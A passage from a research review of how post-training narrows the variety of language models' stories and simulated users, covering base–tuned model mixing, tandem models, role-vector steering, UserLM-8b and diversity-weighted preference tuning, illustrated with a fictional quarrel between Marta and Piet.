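A list like this might well include "let out a long breath", which Marta does in the brass key ending. If the phrase were banned, she might close her eyes instead, and Piet would still hand her the key. The sampler goes back only a few words, to a point where Piet has already apologised, and the text before that still makes a reconciliation likely. Banning "forgave" wouldn't help much either, because Marta could say "It's all right".

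Wording and content can also change separately during training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that variety in vocabulary held steady or rose across the training stages while variety in meaning fell. For story prompts, the effective number of different stories in a set fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the tuned models. Conversely, removing the clichés from Gemini's stories left them almost as recognisable by their narrative features.

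### Mixing a base model with a tuned one

Post-training removes much of the conflict and variety, so the base model is an obvious place to look for them. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), tuned models wrote much less varied stories than base models, even when the tuned models brainstormed first or wrote several stories at once. But base models write poorly on their own. In the study of training stages, the tuned models' stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's.

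One way to use both is to mix their probabilities for each word. Suppose the next word is either "forgave" or "left". The base model gives them 40% and 60%, and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. An equal *geometric mix* multiplies the two probabilities for each word and takes the square root:

- "forgave": √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.60
- "left": √(0.60 × 0.10) ≈ 0.24

After rescaling, these become about 71% and 29%. An ordinary average would give 65% and 35%, which is closer to the base model, but it would also keep more of the base model's mistakes. If the base model gives a nonsensical word a 2% probability and the tuned model gives it 0.001%, the average is about 1% and the geometric mix is under 0.05%.

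Geometric mixing can also weaken the effect of preference tuning without training the model again. Under the ideal rule for preference tuning, an equal mix of the starting model and the tuned one has the same effect as doubling β. In the earlier example, training with β at 0.25 raised the share of hopeful endings from 60% to 92%. An equal mix gives 80%, which is what β at 0.5 would have produced. This match is exact only when mixing the probabilities of whole texts, and mixing word by word approximates it.

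*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) proposes switching between the base and tuned models instead. A router picks the model for each token, using the base model for variety and the tuned model for quality. If the router let the base model choose the word that decides how the quarrel ends, Marta would leave 60% of the time. But the router would have to recognise that word, and the tuned model might bring her back a sentence later.

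### Tandem models

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, combine two models without mixing any probabilities. Their *tandem models* simulate a person in conversation as follows:

1. A base model reads the conversation as plain text and writes several candidates for the person's next message.
2. A tuned model reads the conversation and compares the candidates.
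3. The tuned model chooses one candidate and copies it exactly.

In one version, the tuned model first plans what the person believes and wants. In another, it picks the first candidate that meets every item on a checklist. Base models sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what a speaker wanted, and the tuned model is meant to catch these lapses. It can't rewrite the candidates, so it can't put the message into an assistant's voice.

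Kang and colleagues tested the method on real conversations from five English collections: Reddit threads, two sets of people's chats with chatbots (WildChat and LMSYS), and two sets of conversations in which people make bookings (MultiWOZ) or plan an outing (DialOp). Each system wrote eight versions of a message that a person had sent. The table compares the base and tuned versions of Mistral Small with a tandem in which that base model writes and Qwen3-14B chooses. The first figure is MAUVE, which measures how closely the messages as a whole resemble people's, with 1 the closest. The figure in brackets is the effective number of different messages among the eight.

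| | Base model | Tuned model | Tandem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 0.97 (6.2) | 0.90 (5.1) | 0.93 (5.4) |
| WildChat | 0.97 (6.0) | 0.62 (5.5) | 0.97 (5.1) |
| LMSYS | 0.95 (6.2) | 0.70 (5.3) | 0.94 (5.3) |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 (5.1) | 0.67 (3.9) | 0.87 (3.9) |
| DialOp | 0.59 (6.4) | 0.49 (4.8) | 0.57 (5.8) |

The tandem model's messages were less varied than the base model's in every collection, and in the two chatbot collections they were no more varied than the tuned model's. The abstract's claim that tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity therefore overstates their diversity. But the tandem's messages resembled people's about as closely as the base model's did, and much more closely for MultiWOZ. The MultiWOZ gain depends on which models are paired. When Qwen3's own base model wrote the candidates, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.71 for that base model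 alone.

Having the base model write the candidates matters more than choosing among them. When Qwen3-14B chose among candidates it wrote itself, the effective number of different messages on Reddit was only 3.1.

The study did not rate coherence directly, so it can't show how much coherence the tandem keeps or loses. The closest evidence is a test on MultiWOZ that labelled each turn by its function, such as requesting, informing or thanking. The tandem's sequences of three consecutive turns were closer to people's (a distance of 0.28, where 0 is identical) than the Mistral base model's (0.33) or its tuned version's (0.35). But every simulated message followed a real conversation, so mistakes could not build up. Kang and colleagues did not test fiction or how conversations end.

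The choosing step could bring the reconciliation back into a quarrel. Suppose Piet apologises in 40% of the base model's candidates. A set of eight candidates then has a 98% chance of including at least one apology, so a tuned model that tends to choose apologies can nearly always pick one. Taking the first acceptable candidate would reduce this problem, as long as the checklist doesn't reward kindness.

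### A direction for the user's role

Steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token. Software adds a steering vector, which is another list of the same length, to these activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference between playing a user and playing an assistant. They took 720 real chatbot conversations, 30 from each of 24 categories, and had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Another model removed reflections that didn't fit the role. They recorded the activations at the start of each remaining reflection, averaged them by role, and subtracted the assistant's average from the user's to get a role vector. If the averages were (3,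 1) for the user and (1, 2) for the assistant, the vector would be (2, −1). Both reflections are about the same conversation, so its topic largely cancels out.

They then added the vector at a single layer while the model wrote. In most tests the maximum strength was 0.3, meaning the added vector was 30% as long as the activations. Requests became shorter, more casual and less packed with detail. At the most responsive layers, the requests' score for resembling a user's messages rose by about two points on a five-point scale.

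Jeong and colleagues compared the vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most pointed the opposite way, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". But the similarities were modest, and "deferential" and "patient" pointed towards the user, so the vector isn't simply a control for making a character less agreeable.

The result most relevant to endings is about users who give up on a conversation. The model read 735 real eight-turn conversations and predicted after each turn whether the user would stop there. Steering raised the share of conversations in which it predicted a departure from 48% to 67%, but did little to improve its timing. The real users all stayed until the eighth turn. The model picked the right turn only 4.4% of the time both without steering and with the strongest steering, and 5.9% of the time with a milder setting. Most of the predicted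 departures were therefore too early.

The researchers also had the model play struggling students in maths tutoring. These are the shares of messages that showed each behaviour:

| | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarifying questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

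Misunderstandings became almost as common among the simulated students as among real ones, but doubt and mistakes became far too common. The simulated students still asked about twice as many questions as real students.

Steering also made individuals less distinct. When the prompt described how a particular student wrote, strong steering reduced the conversation's similarity to that student's own from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5. Good descriptions helped much more than steering. Without a description, steering raised similarity from 2.61 to 2.73. A full profile, combined with the real student's message length and an instruction to reason first, brought it to 3.50 without steering.

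Jeong and colleagues found that in 100 longer conversations, of 20 to 40 messages, the model's activations gradually moved away from the user's direction, whichever of four prompts they used. They did not test this in fiction, but if the same happens when a model plays Marta, she may sound most like an assistant near the end, when the quarrel still has to be resolved.

### Steering the tone of a story

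Some researchers have steered stories and emotional tone, but their work doesn't show whether steering can change endings. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) used steering to continue the openings of fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in a different genre. The measure was how often words typical of the new genre appeared, so a story could score well and still end with a neat reconciliation.

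*Conversations* (2025) uses a similar method for emotion. Its vector is the average activation for emotionally expressive texts minus the average for neutral ones, and the researchers chose a strength that balanced emotional tone against fluency. This might help with flattening, but it could make the scene with the brass key more tearful without leaving anything unresolved.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt to fix an event and its outcome, and a vector to change the tone. It also removes the part of the vector that would make the text more positive or negative. This is useful for telling the same event in a different voice, but by design it leaves the outcome unchanged.

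The effects of steering are also hard to judge. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most evaluations rely on classifiers or other models, and that few large studies have examined how people perceive the emotional changes. Researchers could test endings more directly by building a vector from pairs of stories that differ only in whether the conflict is settled, then asking people whether the steered stories leave anything open.

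### Training a model to play the user

Steering has to counteract a model's training every time the model writes. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to be a user from the start, using 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. The model reversed the usual task by learning to write the person's messages, given a short summary of what the person wanted. It also learned to produce a marker after the assistant's last reply to end the chat. Training worked better from a base model than from its chat version.

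The resulting model, UserLM-8b, was much better at stopping. On a different collection of conversations, it scored 63.5 out of 100 for predicting where people had stopped, a score that penalises both missed endings and false alarms. Chat models that the researchers told to play a user scored at most 15.3, and GPT-4o scored 1.4. When an assistant couldn't answer a question and suggested another subject, UserLM-8b stuck to the question 94.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o.

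This addresses two faults of simulated customers, who agree too readily and rarely leave the conversation. But the score only measures when a conversation stops, so it counts an ending whether the user types "thanks, that's perfect" or gives up in disgust.

The assistant also did worse with the new user. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks. UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular function name, more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). These additions may explain some of the difference in scores.

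### Rewarding unusual but good stories

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) give more weight to preference pairs in which the preferred story is unusual, which ordinary preference tuning doesn't take into account. They measure how far the story's meaning and style are from those of the other stories for the same prompt, and they apply this weighting to DPO, among other methods.

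Suppose a prompt has five human-written stories, of which four are identical reconciliations and one is a walkout. After rescaling, each reconciliation has a weight of 0 and the walkout has a weight of 5, so the model learns only from pairs in which readers preferred the walkout. Real stories are never identical, so real weights are less extreme, but the aim is still for the model to learn more from unusual stories that readers preferred. Each pair's weight depends on the preferred story, so an unusual story that readers disliked doesn't benefit.

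Chung and colleagues trained small models on stories from Reddit, using votes to decide which of two stories was better. Judges then compared sets of four stories and found the best Llama model's sets more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison. They favoured the new method over ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons, and DPO in 26%.

One prompt begins with someone asking a new king why he is shaking. GPT-4o repeatedly wrote about a nervous king and the partner who reassures him. The new model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. Ordinary DPO on the same Reddit data also produced more varied stories than the leading chat models did. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from having many human stories for each prompt.

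The judges were five of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written which set. They read summaries instead of full stories and didn't rate the endings.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos got much worse results when they trained Llama with this method on their own version of the data. Only 1.7% of its stories counted as complete, and people rated their quality 1.8 out of 5. The cause of the difference is unclear, but summaries could have hidden some of the problem in the earlier study, since a summary of a story that breaks off can still sound finished.

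Solati Dehkordi and Lampos propose another method, DivLM, with three steps:

1. They train a base model further on 18 million tokens of books.
2. They take the difference between the original base model's internal settings and its chat version's, and add 60% of it to the retrained model.
3. They use reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories, rewarding a mix of genres, tones, styles and names once a story is good enough.

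Adding back more than 60% made the stories more reliable but less varied, the same trade-off as with mixing probabilities. With Llama, the average group of ten stories covered 83% of the three tones (humorous, sombre and neutral), up from 60% for the ordinary chat model. The first two steps alone reached 72%. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the chat model left the figure at 60%, so going back to the base model was important. In a test with human readers, DivLM scored 3.9 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 3.0 for the method of Chung and colleagues.

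Stories can vary in tone and still end the same way. DivLM's reward may favour neat resolutions, because it includes a mark for completeness. The share of stories that earned this mark rose from 73% to 98.5%. Much of that increase may be useful if the chat model's stories were breaking off. But if the judge also treats an open ending as incomplete, the scene in which Piet looks for his car keys would lose marks.

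*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that variety in emotional arcs and types of opening still collapses when models receive training meant to preserve diversity. The usual measures of variation in wording or general meaning miss this. A model can therefore do well on most tests of diversity and still take its characters through the same ups and downs. This matters for endings because they are much more closely tied to a story's emotional arc than to its genre.

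### Training on an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also tested whether training a model on literature would change the minds of the expert readers who had strongly preferred human writing. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The models and trained writers each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in an author's style, and readers compared them without knowing the source.

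After fine-tuning, expert readers preferred the models' excerpts for quality by odds of 1.87 to 1, and general readers by more than five to one. The odds that expert readers would choose the model's excerpt as more faithful to the author's style were 0.16 to 1 when the models were only prompted and 8.16 to 1 after fine-tuning. A detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. For a typical author, fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost $81.

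Fine-tuning can therefore remove much of what makes a chat model's prose recognisable, including its density of clichés. The paper quotes the novelist Vauhini Vara's remark that "great endings aren't upbeat", but it doesn't measure endings. The prompts also specified the content in detail, so the models supplied style and voice more than plot. A model could learn to describe Piet's silence as a particular novelist would and still have him hand over the key if it had to choose what happened next. Researchers could test this by giving the fine-tuned models only the openings of unfamiliar stories and comparing the models' endings with the authors'.
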